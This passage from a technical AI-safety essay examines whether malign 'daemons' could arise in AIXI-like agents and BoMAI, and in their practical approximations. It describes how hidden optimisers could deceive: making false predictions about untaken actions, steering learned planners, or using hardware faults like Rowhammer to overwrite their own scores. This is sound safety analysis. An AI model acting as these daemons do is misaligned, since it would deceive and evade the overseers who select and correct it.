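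The inhabitants only have to be easier to read than the camera, so this reply deals with the claim that control is impossible. The same critic also objects that the direct program could make the anthropic update too, which is harder to answer. A programmer could write "sample a data stream that someone is using for an important prediction", with no civilisation and no later betrayal. In the table this would cut the direct program from 500 bits to 460, plus the bits needed to describe the universal prior inside a program. If that description takes fewer than 10 bits, the direct program wins. Christiano thinks it takes far more bits than a simple universe with life in it. The critic thinks the inhabitants face the same overhead, since they too have to represent the prior somewhere in their world. Neither has calculated it, and intuitions differ even among people who have discussed it at length.

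nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a related objection. The argument requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute the universal prior exactly, yet they must anticipate its predictions. A reply in the same discussion argues that such gaps are very common, because algorithms that solve the same problem differ enormously in efficiency, but concedes that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. This condition is easy to meet under exact inference over all programs, since almost any algorithm is more efficient, but it is a more serious constraint on practical systems.

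Another defence of the prior is its accuracy guarantee, which limits its total excess error over all time to the length of the true program. A prediction that gives the correct outcome a probability of only one in a thousand uses up about 10 bits, so if the true program is 500 bits long, the guarantee permits about 50 such errors, and they can happen at any time. One participant in a 2025 discussion argued that a daemon could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction, or could lie only about actions that nobody is likely to take. Guarantees about total error are therefore weak protection when one bad decision can be disastrous, which is a reason to consider algorithms that defer to a human when models disagree.

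### Taylor's argument about ideal agents

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor considers an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens may have reason to supply a rocket that works, but they may also fill it with robots that pursue the aliens' values. Taylor finds the agent's position odd and asks why it should get a better rocket by thinking about aliens thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets itself.

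Her toy model treats a rocket design as a string of bits. The design works if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial and error would take about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, attempts. A design is treacherous if its first bit is 1. The agent wants a rocket that works and, less strongly, one that is not treacherous. The civilisation wants a rocket that works and is treacherous, and it knows one working design of each kind.

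The civilisation sends the treacherous design. The agent checks that the design works and can see that it is treacherous, but accepts it because a treacherous rocket is better than no rocket. Nobody deceives the agent in this model. Consulting the aliens serves the agent's own goal, and the agent does worse than it might have only because the civilisation knows something the agent does not.

If the agent knew what the civilisation knows, it would ignore the advice and use the other working design. Taylor argues that an ideal agent should be able to get this knowledge, because it is running the simulation and could in principle learn every fact that the simulated aliens use. On this view, daemons come from a difference in knowledge between the agent and the processes inside it, which should not exist if the agent has unlimited computation.

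Taylor soon qualified the claim in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*. She writes that it probably does not hold in every case, and that an agent making the best use of limited resources would contain daemons and use some of those resources to control them. She compares this with cancer in whales. Cancer can kill a whale, but any animal that lives as whales do needs defences against it, so whales are at no special disadvantage. An agent's defences against daemons could still take a lot of resources. If the agent consists of subagents within subagents, and each level uses 10% more resources for security, the increases may compound. With ten levels, total resource use would be about 2.6 times as high.

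Her original argument also does not carry over directly to AIXI. Bayes' rule weights a program by its length and the accuracy of its past predictions, and no step extracts what a simulated civilisation knows and applies it to the agent's own goals. If a program with a high weight predicts disaster unless the agent takes a certain action, AIXI treats this as evidence about the world. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the program's weight is justified.

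### Whether the weights are a mistake

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to think that exact Bayesian inference already admits daemons. Wyeth reasoned that if exact inference concludes that the agent may be inside a simulation whose operators will interfere, then perhaps the agent should believe this, and no attack has taken place. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives up part of this view. The universal prior gives no more weight to the hypothesis that a computer inside the universe is receiving the data than to the hypothesis that the data come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. We know that any predictor we build will be on an inhabited planet, but a direct program needs extra bits to specify this.

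Simulators get much of this automatically, because they care only about decision-makers. Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai in which the simulators' universe and ours have the same laws but different starting conditions. The program for the real Earth consists of the laws, our starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a simulated Earth uses the same laws, but with the simulators' starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs have similar lengths and the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together far outweigh the original. Dai's calculation assumes that the pointers are about equally long, although picking one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits by itself. It also assumes that civilisations like ours often go on to run such simulations.

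Wyeth thinks that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on demanding assumptions about the simulators. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. They must care about influencing other universes, have computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals whose reasoning they cannot fully predict. Their influence should also fade, because they would intervene at important moments that take few bits to specify, and such moments become rare over time. A predictor that sees no interference should eventually conclude that nobody is going to interfere, but this could take many years, so it is little reassurance early on. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

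A reviewer of Xu's post finds the same fault but draws a more worrying conclusion. The reviewer calls an agent Cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations, as AIXI's do. For such an agent, every hypothesis about the physical world needs extra rules that connect the world to the agent's sensors, and simulators can make those rules simple. The attack needs a Cartesian agent, a preference for simple explanations and enough reasoning power to estimate what other civilisations would do, but it doesn't need an exact universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, similarly holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general argument can replace it. If they are right, approximation may not remove the problem, since a capable approximate agent could reason its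 way to the same hypotheses.

The natural remedy would be an agent that treats itself as part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct version, joint AIXI, which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In one environment they consider, each action, a 0 or a 1, is returned as the next percept. A person would see the pattern at once, but for some sequences of actions the universal distribution never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next percept matching the action just taken. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

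The failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence on its own. They do not discuss malign priors, so their result neither supports nor undermines Christiano's argument. It shows that removing the Cartesian assumption in the simplest way can damage ordinary learning. They prefer an approach based on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. These oracles allow an agent's hypotheses to include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses them to construct an embedded agent of this kind. Including the true world among the hypotheses does not ensure that it outweighs the malign ones.

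### Whether outside intelligences could control BoMAI

Michael Cohen had suggested that everything seemed to be "conspiring to make the agent benign" throughout its life. In the 2019 forum discussion of BoMAI, Dai said that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control the agent before it became benign. Cohen agreed, but did not think that aliens would control it.

The discussion turned to a world-model in which an alien superintelligence predicts the operator efficiently. Cohen compared the aliens' prediction algorithm with a program that simulates aliens who decide to run it and later betray the agent. The second program does everything the first does and more, so he expected it to be longer and slower. He was 97% confident that running an algorithm on a computer inside a simulated world would take at least twice as long as running it directly, and 75% confident that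 having life evolve there would slow it down enormously.

Christiano doubted that the honest algorithm would be simpler to specify. A program that simulates a civilisation doesn't have to contain a good prediction method, because the civilisation can search for one, whereas an honest program must either contain the method or search for it itself. Christiano also thought that malign models would probably take over at finite times under the first draft's prior, because its penalty on computation would have no effect until extremely late. Cohen said he could not rule this out and put the chance at about one in five.

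Cohen was confident partly because BoMAI uses a single MAP model. In a weighted mixture, he thought, a group of malign programs with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight might cooperate and take over. Under MAP selection, only the program with the most weight has any influence, so such a group gains nothing by cooperating. Christiano did not see how this helped. If most of the weight belongs to malign programs, the heaviest program is probably malign too, since choosing it is much like drawing one at random from the prior. MAP selection therefore protects BoMAI only if malign programs hold a minority of the weight.

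The memory penalty in the published version of BoMAI changes which alien models get low prior weight. It does not apply between episodes, so a simulated civilisation can evolve, study the operator and make its plans then without penalty. Only the predictor it prepares for the next episode has to fit into the limited memory. If that predictor runs on simulated matter, it will probably need several memory cells for each bit it stores. If the true model needs 1,000 cells and the aliens' predictor needs 2,000, then with $\beta = 1/2$ the extra 1,000 cells divide the alien model's prior weight by about $10^{301}$, far more than any saving in the bit-counting above could offset.

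The penalty gives much less protection against a rough predictor. Early on, the agent has seen so little that a model much smaller than the true one may fit its experience. Aliens could prepare such a model even with wasteful hardware. An honest version of the same predictor would need fewer cells, but might take more bits to describe if only a long search can find it. Lowering $\beta$ helps the honest version because it makes each cell count for more relative to a bit of description. One cell counts as much as 1 bit at $\beta = 1/2$ and about 10 bits at $\beta = 1/1000$. Nobody has calculated how small $\beta$ would have to be.

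The theorem also does not exclude models merely for containing a simulated civilisation. A model would count as benign if its civilisation honestly predicted the operator's entries for every possible action. Only the Space Requirements assumption excludes a civilisation that lies solely about actions BoMAI does not take. Before the limit, a civilisation could steer what BoMAI tells the operator if its model had the most weight for just one episode.

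## Replacing exact inference with a search for a good model

BoMAI selects exactly among all computable world-models. A practical agent can compare a smaller class of models exactly, or it can search a large class and accept the best model it finds. A search leaves some models indistinguishable from the best one under the selection rule, and a daemon among them may be selected even though exact inference would have rejected it. But a limited search may never reach the elaborate programs that make the universal prior look malign.

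### Exact inference over a small class

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an agent that learned tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone. Its world-models are context trees. A context tree sorts past moments by the last few bits of the record, up to a maximum depth $D$, and each leaf counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, a leaf gives the next bit the following probability of being 1:

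$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

There are 26 possible trees of depth 3 or less, and about 210 billion of depth 6 or less. The agent averages over all of them with context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. At each node $s$, the algorithm gives equal prior weight to stopping there and to splitting the record by one more bit:

$$P_w(s) = \tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{count}}(s) + \tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s)$$

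Here $P_{\mathrm{count}}(s)$ is the probability that a single pair of counts at $s$ would have given to the bits seen there. $P_w(0s)$ and $P_w(1s)$ come from the same calculation for the two longer contexts. A new bit affects only one path through the tree, so the work per bit grows in proportion to $D$, not to the number of trees.

Take $D = 1$ and a record that alternates between 0 and 1. One tree ignores the past and the other uses the previous bit. After eight bits, the first tree assigns the record a probability of about 0.0011 and the second about 0.075, so the second has 98.6% of the weight.

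A context tree gives a daemon almost nothing to use. It consists of counts and a rule for finding the right pair, with no room for a search or a goal. It also cannot contain a prepared false prediction, because its probabilities come from the record and a leaf with no data gives even odds. Model B in the two-button example, which started with an untested figure of 0.9 for the right button, could not be a context tree. The class of context trees therefore satisfies Arbital's second condition, that the space of solutions is too restricted to contain a daemon.

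The same restriction excludes the true world, because no tree in the class can represent effects that last longer than $D$ bits of the record. Cohen and colleagues point out that finite memory is enough to model what happens in BoMAI's room during an episode, since the room has finitely many configurations. But a table needs an entry for each configuration, and even twenty objects with ten possible states each have $10^{20}$ configurations.

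Prior Support therefore fails, and the first two steps of the safety proof fail with it. The mixture still has a weaker guarantee. After $n$ bits, its total prediction loss exceeds the best tree's by at most the length of that tree's description plus roughly $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per leaf, though the best tree may itself predict badly.

The definition of a benign model also fits such a class poorly. A crude model's rewards may not match any real-world feature exactly, so a context tree could count as non-benign under the proof's definition even though nothing in it pursues a goal. This kind of agent would need a different safety argument, perhaps that its model of the outside world is too crude to support a plan there. That argument gets weaker as the class gets richer, and nobody has established how rich a class must be before it can contain a daemon.

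### A search that comes within a fixed fraction of the best

Suppose instead that the class still includes the true environment $\mu$, but the agent's search is only guaranteed to return a model $\tilde\nu$ whose posterior weight is at least a fraction $\delta$ of the highest. Exact selection is the case $\delta = 1$. Cohen and colleagues do not consider approximate search, so the calculations below extend their proofs.

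Let $\rho$ be the mixture of all models that use more memory than $\mu$ during episodes, and let $w(\rho)$ be their total prior weight. If the search returns one of these models after a history $h$, then

$$w(\rho\mid h)\;\ge\; w(\tilde\nu\mid h)\;\ge\;\delta\,\max_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\;\ge\;\delta\,w(\mu\mid h)$$

By Bayes' rule, this means that

$$\frac{P_\rho(h)}{P_\mu(h)}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\,w(\mu)}{w(\rho)}$$

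When $\mu$ generates the history, Ville's inequality limits the chance that this ratio ever reaches a value $c$ to at most $1/c$. Hence

$$P\big[\text{the search ever returns a model larger than }\mu\big]\;\le\;\frac{w(\rho)}{\delta\,w(\mu)}$$

The chance that it does so infinitely often cannot be higher. As $\beta$ goes to 0, $w(\rho)/w(\mu)$ does too, so for any fixed $\delta$ the bound still vanishes. The bound holds however the search chooses among the eligible models, even if an adversary makes the choice.

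Slack requires a prior that favours $\mu$ more strongly. With $\delta = 1/1000$, keeping the risk below one in a thousand requires $\mu$ to have a prior advantage of a million to one over the larger models, instead of a thousand to one. Under the 2019 prior, every larger model has at least one extra cell of memory, so the designers can achieve this by dividing $\beta$ by 1,000. But if $\mu$ needs 1,000 cells, this divides its own prior weight by $10^{3000}$ before rescaling, and the guarantee that the mentor will soon become unnecessary weakens accordingly. The 2021 prior also counts each extra internal state as a small fraction of a cell, so $\beta$ may have to fall much further.

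The accuracy step also still holds. If we list the models and group together all those after the first $n$, the group's prior weight goes to 0 as $n$ grows. By the same inequality, so does the chance that any model in the group ever reaches a fraction $\delta$ of the weight of $\mu$. With probability 1, therefore, the search returns only finitely many different models over the agent's whole life. If it returns one of them infinitely often, that model's weight keeps coming back to at least $\delta$ times the weight of $\mu$. Since the ratio of the two weights converges, its limit must be above zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions then implies that the model's predictions about the entire future converge to the truth.

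So the Eventual Benignity theorem holds for every fixed $\delta$ above zero if the Space Requirements assumption is true. With a smaller $\delta$, the selected model may take longer to become accurate, but the original theorem gave no bound on that time either.

The reward result also requires accuracy about the mentor's actions, which Cohen and colleagues derive from a lower bound on the expected information gain. With an approximate search, their bound becomes

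$$\mathrm{IG}(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\delta^3 z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,\big)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error and $z$ is the lowest weight that the true pair of environment and mentor policy ever has. One factor of $\delta$ appears because the agent may give less probability to the event that would reveal the error. The other two appear because less weight moves when that event happens, and the bound squares the movement. The right-hand side is still positive, so errors of any fixed size eventually stop. However, the limit on the number of episodes with such errors grows as $1/\delta^6$, which at $\delta = 1/10$ makes it a million times as high.

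This assumes that the agent still calculates the information gain over all pairs of models and policies. If it used only the models its search had found, and those models agreed about the results of the mentor's actions, it would expect to learn nothing about the environment. It might then stop calling the mentor while its predictions were still wrong. A daemon could therefore also have influence through the choice of models for this calculation. Cohen and colleagues note that even with exact inference, the agent cannot determine the factor that links its expected information gain to its prediction error.

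### Why practical searches offer no such fraction

The fraction $\delta$ must stay fixed for the agent's whole life. A copy of $\mu$ with ten unused memory cells predicts exactly as $\mu$ does, so evidence never lowers its weight relative to $\mu$, which can stay at about $\beta^{10}$ under the 2019 prior. If $\delta$ falls below this relative weight over time, the search may return the copy forever. The copy is harmless, but the lemma would no longer exclude large models.

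If a search judges models by their average loss, we should expect $\delta$ to fall as the record grows. Loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. To stay within a fraction $\delta$ of the best model, a model's description length plus total loss can exceed the best model's by at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, however long the record is. Suppose the search finds a model whose average loss is only 0.001 bits per step higher than the best model's. After a million steps the difference is 1,000 bits, so $\delta$ is about $10^{-301}$. After ten million steps it is about $10^{-3010}$.

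A local search over programs, for example, starts with some program, makes small random edits, and keeps an edit if it lowers the sum of program length and total loss. It can get stuck at a program that no single edit improves, even though a much better one exists. The search also cannot determine how much better the best program is. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system has a limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular record's shortest program is longer than that limit. So for a long record, the search can never rule out a far shorter program with far more weight.

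Some random searches don't need to find a maximum. If they run long enough, they draw each model with a probability equal to its posterior weight. In any episode, the chance of drawing a model larger than $\mu$ is then at most $w(\rho)/w(\mu)$ on average over possible histories. This bound is useful for a single episode, but the agent makes a new draw in each one. If the bound is one in a million, the agent can expect up to ten such draws in ten million episodes, and it no longer follows that the selected model is benign from some point on.

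Local search probably offers some protection against the simulated civilisations in Paul Christiano's argument. A program that simulates another universe predicts nothing useful until it is almost complete, so no chain of small improvements leads to it. The search would have to find it by chance, and the probability that random bits produce a particular 150-bit program is $2^{-150}$.

A smaller internal optimiser is easier to reach. A few lines of code that try several prediction rules and keep the one that fits best would improve predictions immediately, and later edits could strengthen that code. It would be a mesa-optimiser, though not yet a daemon. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, treats failures of this kind as a problem with the agent's initial beliefs, or prior. If the agent's prior differs enough from its user's, the agent may settle on a hypothesis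 that the user would never have endorsed. Local search in effect changes the prior, because it favours programs that are easy to reach over those that are merely short, and nobody has chosen or checked the resulting prior.

### A model that errs once in a million steps

The gap between average loss and total loss is easiest to see in a model that makes very rare mistakes. Suppose a world-model agrees with the truth at every step except when a certain trigger occurs, which happens with a probability of one in a million per step. When it occurs, the true outcome is certain, but the model gives that outcome a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Each such mistake costs 20 bits, so the average excess loss is

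$$10^{-6}\times 20 = 0.00002 \text{ bits per step}$$

A search that accepts any model within 0.001 bits per step of the best has a tolerance fifty times as large as this, so its acceptance rule does not favour the true model.

Until the first trigger, even an exact Bayesian has no evidence against the faulty model. The chance that no trigger has occurred is 90% after 100,000 steps, 37% after a million and 5% after three million. Exact inference still selects the true model during this period if that model has the higher prior weight. At the first trigger, the faulty model's weight relative to the true model's drops by a factor of about a million.

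Suppose the two models begin with equal weight and the search guarantees $\delta = 2^{-20}$. The faulty model remains eligible after one trigger but not after two. Under a rule based on average loss, it may remain eligible forever, because its average loss stays close to 0.00002 bits no matter how many triggers occur.

This model also falls outside the Space Requirements assumption, which is supposed to exclude models like it. The chance of a trigger in a 1,000-step episode is about 0.1%, so on any test that covers one episode the model's probabilities are within about 0.001 of the truth. But the assumption applies only to models that are accurate about the entire future, and this one is not, because over an unlimited future the trigger is certain to occur. The assumption therefore does not imply that the model must use more memory than $\mu$. The proof relies on the accuracy step to remove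 it, and that step works only if mistakes add up and are never averaged away.

A random trigger is a mild case because it will eventually appear in the data. If a daemon makes false predictions only about actions the agent never takes, no data will contradict them.

### Gradient descent on one network

Most current AI systems obtain their models by gradient descent on a neural network. The network has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training repeatedly changes them by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. With a penalty on unlikely parameters, the total loss is

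$$L(\theta) = -\log_2 w(\theta)\;-\;\sum_t \log_2 P_\theta(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the percept at step $t$, $h_{<t}$ the history before it and $a_t$ the action. Apart from a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight, so its lowest point is the MAP model among networks of that shape. Training is thus a search for a MAP model, but it can stop at parameters far from the lowest point, and like local program search it offers no fixed $\delta$.

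A sufficiently large network can implement a search procedure, so the class may be broad enough to contain a daemon. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a model could do well on its training loss yet act unsafely in a different setting. It lists a hidden optimiser as one possible cause, alongside more ordinary ones such as a shift in the inputs or a badly specified reward.

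Gradient descent responds to rare mistakes differently from Bayes' rule. If each update uses a batch of 1,000 steps, only about one batch in a thousand contains the trigger from the example above. The other updates affect the network's prediction at the trigger only as a side effect of changes made for other inputs. When the trigger does appear, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the entire model, whereas gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed outcome more probable. This may correct one bad response without changing the process that produced it, so a network with an internal optimiser and a second trigger could make a similar mistake later.

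Training a single network also leaves out the alternative models, while BoMAI's rule for calling the mentor depends on the weights assigned to the whole set of models. One network gives probabilities for what will happen next, but does not by itself show which other models fit the record equally well. Designers could train several networks and compare them, though networks with the same architecture and training data may share the same faults.

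Designers might also restrict what the system learns. Its world-model could be a large passive store of facts and relations, read and edited by a fixed algorithm written by humans. Such a system would have no daemon in the usual sense, although the fixed algorithm could still behave badly when it uses the store. A network trained end to end has no such division between store and algorithm unless someone builds one in.

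### A network trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) try to train a network to predict as Solomonoff's method does. They generate random programs for a universal computer, run them under limits on computation, and train networks to predict the next symbol of the output. Their results suggest that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. The experiments test sequence prediction and do not involve an agent that chooses actions.

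The method works because of a simple property of the loss. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture, which first draws a program from the prior and then draws a sequence from the program. The expected total loss of a network $P_\theta$ on such sequences is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2 P_\theta(x)\big] = \mathrm{Ent}(\xi) + \mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's predictions are from those of the mixture $\xi$. The second term is zero only when the two predict identically. The network would then give the Bayesian answer without storing any mixture weights or comparing any programs.

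If malign programs dominate the universal prior at some important decision, a network that matches the prior exactly will make the same predictions as they do. A network trained on sampled programs is unlikely to learn those predictions from its data. A trillion samples is about $2^{40}$, so most individual programs of much more than 40 bits will never appear. No program could simulate a civilisation within a practical limit on running time, either. The network would therefore have no examples of malign reasoning to copy, though it might still arrive at similar reasoning by generalising.

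The larger difficulty is that the training guarantee covers the wrong histories. Suppose the divergence is only $\kappa$ bits over the whole sequence. The mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true world $\mu$ does. If the agent's actual experience comes from $\mu$, one can therefore conclude only that the expected total error relative to the mixture is at most

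$$\frac{\kappa}{w(\mu)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.001$, this is about one bit if the true world takes 10 bits to describe, which is a good guarantee, but about $3\times10^{147}$ bits if it takes 500, which is far too weak to be useful. Real experience is then so improbable under the sampling process that the network could treat it in any way without noticeably affecting its training loss, so the agent's whole life plays the role of the trigger in the rare-trigger example.

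BoMAI's safety proof does not carry over to this method, even if the imitation is good. The proof concerns one selected model and its memory, whereas the network imitates a weighted average that always includes some large models. Penalising memory in the sampling process would reduce the influence of these models on the average but not exclude them. The penalty would also apply only to the sampled programs, leaving the network's own internal computation unrestricted.

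### Daemons that exploit the machine

All the daemons discussed so far would influence the agent through predictions. Kosoy distinguishes these from what she calls non-Cartesian daemons, which break the Cartesian assumption that an agent's computation is separate from the world it models and that a hypothesis can affect the world only through its output. The assumption can fail because real programs run on physical hardware. Kosoy's example is code that uses a hardware exploit, where running the program causes the harm, rather than believing its predictions.

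Rowhammer, a known hardware fault, shows that this is possible in principle. On some memory chips, a program that reads certain cells rapidly enough can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. In a search over programs, a candidate could use such a fault to overwrite its own score, and the search would then select it even if its predictions were worthless.

The bound with $\delta$ does not protect against a non-Cartesian daemon, because it limits only which models the search returns, and such a daemon can act as soon as the search runs it. A candidate that the search tries once and rejects may already have changed the machine. Cohen and colleagues state that their theorem, like other results in computer science, assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. They specify a formally verified operating system with no connection to the outside world. Verification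 can rule out many software faults, but it usually assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. The sealed room would still limit what a compromised computer could do during an episode, but it would not preserve the agent's lack of ambition, since the program in control might no longer maximise the current episode's reward.

The exposure differs greatly between methods. Context-tree weighting only updates counts, and a neural network performs a fixed set of arithmetic operations whatever its parameters are, so neither gives a learned model much opportunity to issue unusual instructions. A search over programs runs arbitrary code by design. The method of Grau-Moya and colleagues also runs arbitrary code to generate its training data, but it draws the programs at random and does not favour those that manipulate a score. An interpreter that checks every memory access would remove the more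 obvious attacks on either system but make it somewhat slower. For agents that run programs of their own choosing, Kosoy suggests slightly randomising the exact code on each run, which could defeat an exploit that depends on a precise sequence of instructions. She expects that guarantees of this kind are possible but has not proved one.

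## Replacing exhaustive planning with sampled or learned planning

A world-model is benign if its rewards do not depend on what the current episode's actions cause in the outside world. Even if BoMAI finds a benign world-model, it still has to plan, and no computer can examine every plan. Practical planners sample a small number of futures, and many use trained networks to choose which futures to sample and to estimate how promising each one is. A daemon in such a network could steer the agent even though the world-model is benign.

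### Expectimax and Monte Carlo tree search

Expectimax, the exact planning step, takes its probabilities from the world-model and only does arithmetic with them, so there is nothing to train. But it needs a lot of computation. In the simplified Pac-Man game that Veness and colleagues used, an action takes 2 bits and a percept takes 24, so each step multiplies the number of branches by up to $2^{26}$, or 67 million. A plan four steps long has up to $2\times10^{31}$ branches. Their agent instead simulated 500 futures before each move while it learned the game.

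It chose those futures by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible histories and keeps a visit count $T$ and a value estimate $\hat V$ at each node. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Selection: starting from the present, the search picks an action at each node by the rule below and draws a percept at random from the world-model, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one node there.
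3. Rollout: it continues to the horizon with random actions, while the world-model supplies the percepts.
4. Backup: it adds up the rewards and updates the average at every node it passed through.

The selection rule is

$$\arg\max_a\;\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{mR}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}\;\right]$$

where $h$ is the history at the node, $ha$ is that history followed by action $a$, $m$ is the number of steps left, $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has neglected. An action with no visits counts as infinitely attractive, so the search tries every action at least once.

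For example, suppose the search has visited a node 100 times with $C=1$. It chose left 60 times, with a scaled average of 0.50, and right 40 times, with a scaled average of 0.45. Left scores 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78 and right scores 0.45 + 0.34 = 0.79, so the search chooses right again. If this simulation returns 0.86, the backup raises the average for right to 0.46.

As the number of simulations grows, the search tree approaches the full expectimax tree and the chance of choosing an inferior action goes to zero, regardless of how actions are chosen in rollouts. With a limited budget, the planner can fall well short of the best plan, by an amount that depends on the task. Veness and colleagues compared their tree search with a simpler planner that runs the same number of random simulations but builds no tree. The average reward per step differed by 0.05 or less on seven of eight test tasks, which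 gave no sign that on the eighth, Extended Tiger, the tree search would average 3.97 and the simpler planner −0.97.

Neither planner contains anything that training has shaped. Their mistakes can be expensive, but they do not serve a goal.

### Where a trained component enters

In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a context-tree predictor to imitate the actions that their tree search chose, then used it instead of random actions in the rollouts. The agent performed significantly better in a small maze, and results were similar on the other tasks they tried. This is the first step in the sequence where a trained component steers the planning. A neural network in the same position might contain a daemon, though a context tree cannot.

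A daemon confined to the rollouts would have limited power. The world-model still supplies the rewards, so the daemon could make a good action look bad by playing badly after it, but it could not make an action look better, on average, than it would if the best plan followed it. More simulations would also reduce the daemon's influence, because the search tree would grow and leave fewer of the simulated actions to the rollouts.

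Game-playing programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero give trained networks a much larger role. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how this works in KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network has a policy output, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The value output replaces the rollouts. Programs of this type usually select moves by a rule such as

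$$\arg\max_a\;\left[Q(h,a)+c\,P(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}\right]$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far, $P$ is the policy output, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant.

Under this rule, an untried move is no longer guaranteed a visit. Suppose the policy output gives a move a probability of 0.0001, and the program provisionally rates untried moves 0.1 below the current favourite. With $c=1$, the move's bonus is $0.0001\sqrt{N}$, which makes up the difference only after about a million visits. A daemon in the policy output could hide a move this way. A daemon in the value output would have more freedom than one in the rollouts, because it could report values, too high as well as too low, that no line of play would produce.

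KataGo learns by playing against itself. The policy output learns to match the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict the winner, so each search helps train the network that guides later searches. If the policy output wrongly gives a move almost no probability, the search seldom examines that move and produces little evidence to correct the mistake.

### A learned policy with no search

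Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the search altogether. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) places it at the extreme end of the practice of training a policy to imitate a search. The agent keeps one weighted mixture $\xi$ over world-models and another, $\zeta$, over policies that it might itself be following. It then takes the action

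$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. People arguably plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing exactly what we will later decide to do.

The agent can keep choosing a worse action because it mispredicts what it would do next. Imagine a two-step task in which going up gives a reward of 0.1 each time and going down gives nothing, except that a second down in a row gives 1. The agent predicts with certainty that after going up it would go up again, and it predicts with 95% probability that after going down it would go up. It therefore values going down at 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 and going up at 0.2, so it goes up, whereas an exact planner would go down twice and get 1. If the agent ever went down once, it would calculate that a second down gives 1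 and would choose it, but it never gets there and so never corrects the prediction.

Whether Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI is in dispute. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports the original result that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls those assumptions unjustified, a criticism it credits to Cole Wyeth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains a theorem that, for any fixed number of steps an agent of this kind plans ahead, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never converges to optimal planning. Self-AIXI therefore does not always converge to AIXI.

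A daemon can also make untested predictions through the self-model. Many candidate policies may fit everything the agent has done so far but differ in what they predict it would do in situations it has never entered. If the most heavily weighted candidates contain a daemon, it can predict that the agent would blunder after a certain action. The agent then avoids that action, so the prediction remains untested. A deceptive world-model can similarly make false predictions about actions the agent does not take, but manipulation through the self-model does not require any world-model to be deceptive.

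*A Model-Free Universal AI* addresses this by making the agent act at random in a small fraction of steps, which tests such predictions and lets the agent come within a fixed margin of optimal in the limit. BoMAI could not easily adopt this, because its human mentor is there to avoid the dangers of random exploration. A fixed margin is also a weaker safety guarantee than it appears.

### How a daemon could use slack in planning

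Let $V^*$ be the value of the best plan under a benign model $\nu$. A planner that is guaranteed only to come within $\varepsilon$ of this value may return any plan in the set

$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\{\pi : V^\pi_\nu\ge V^*-\varepsilon\}$$

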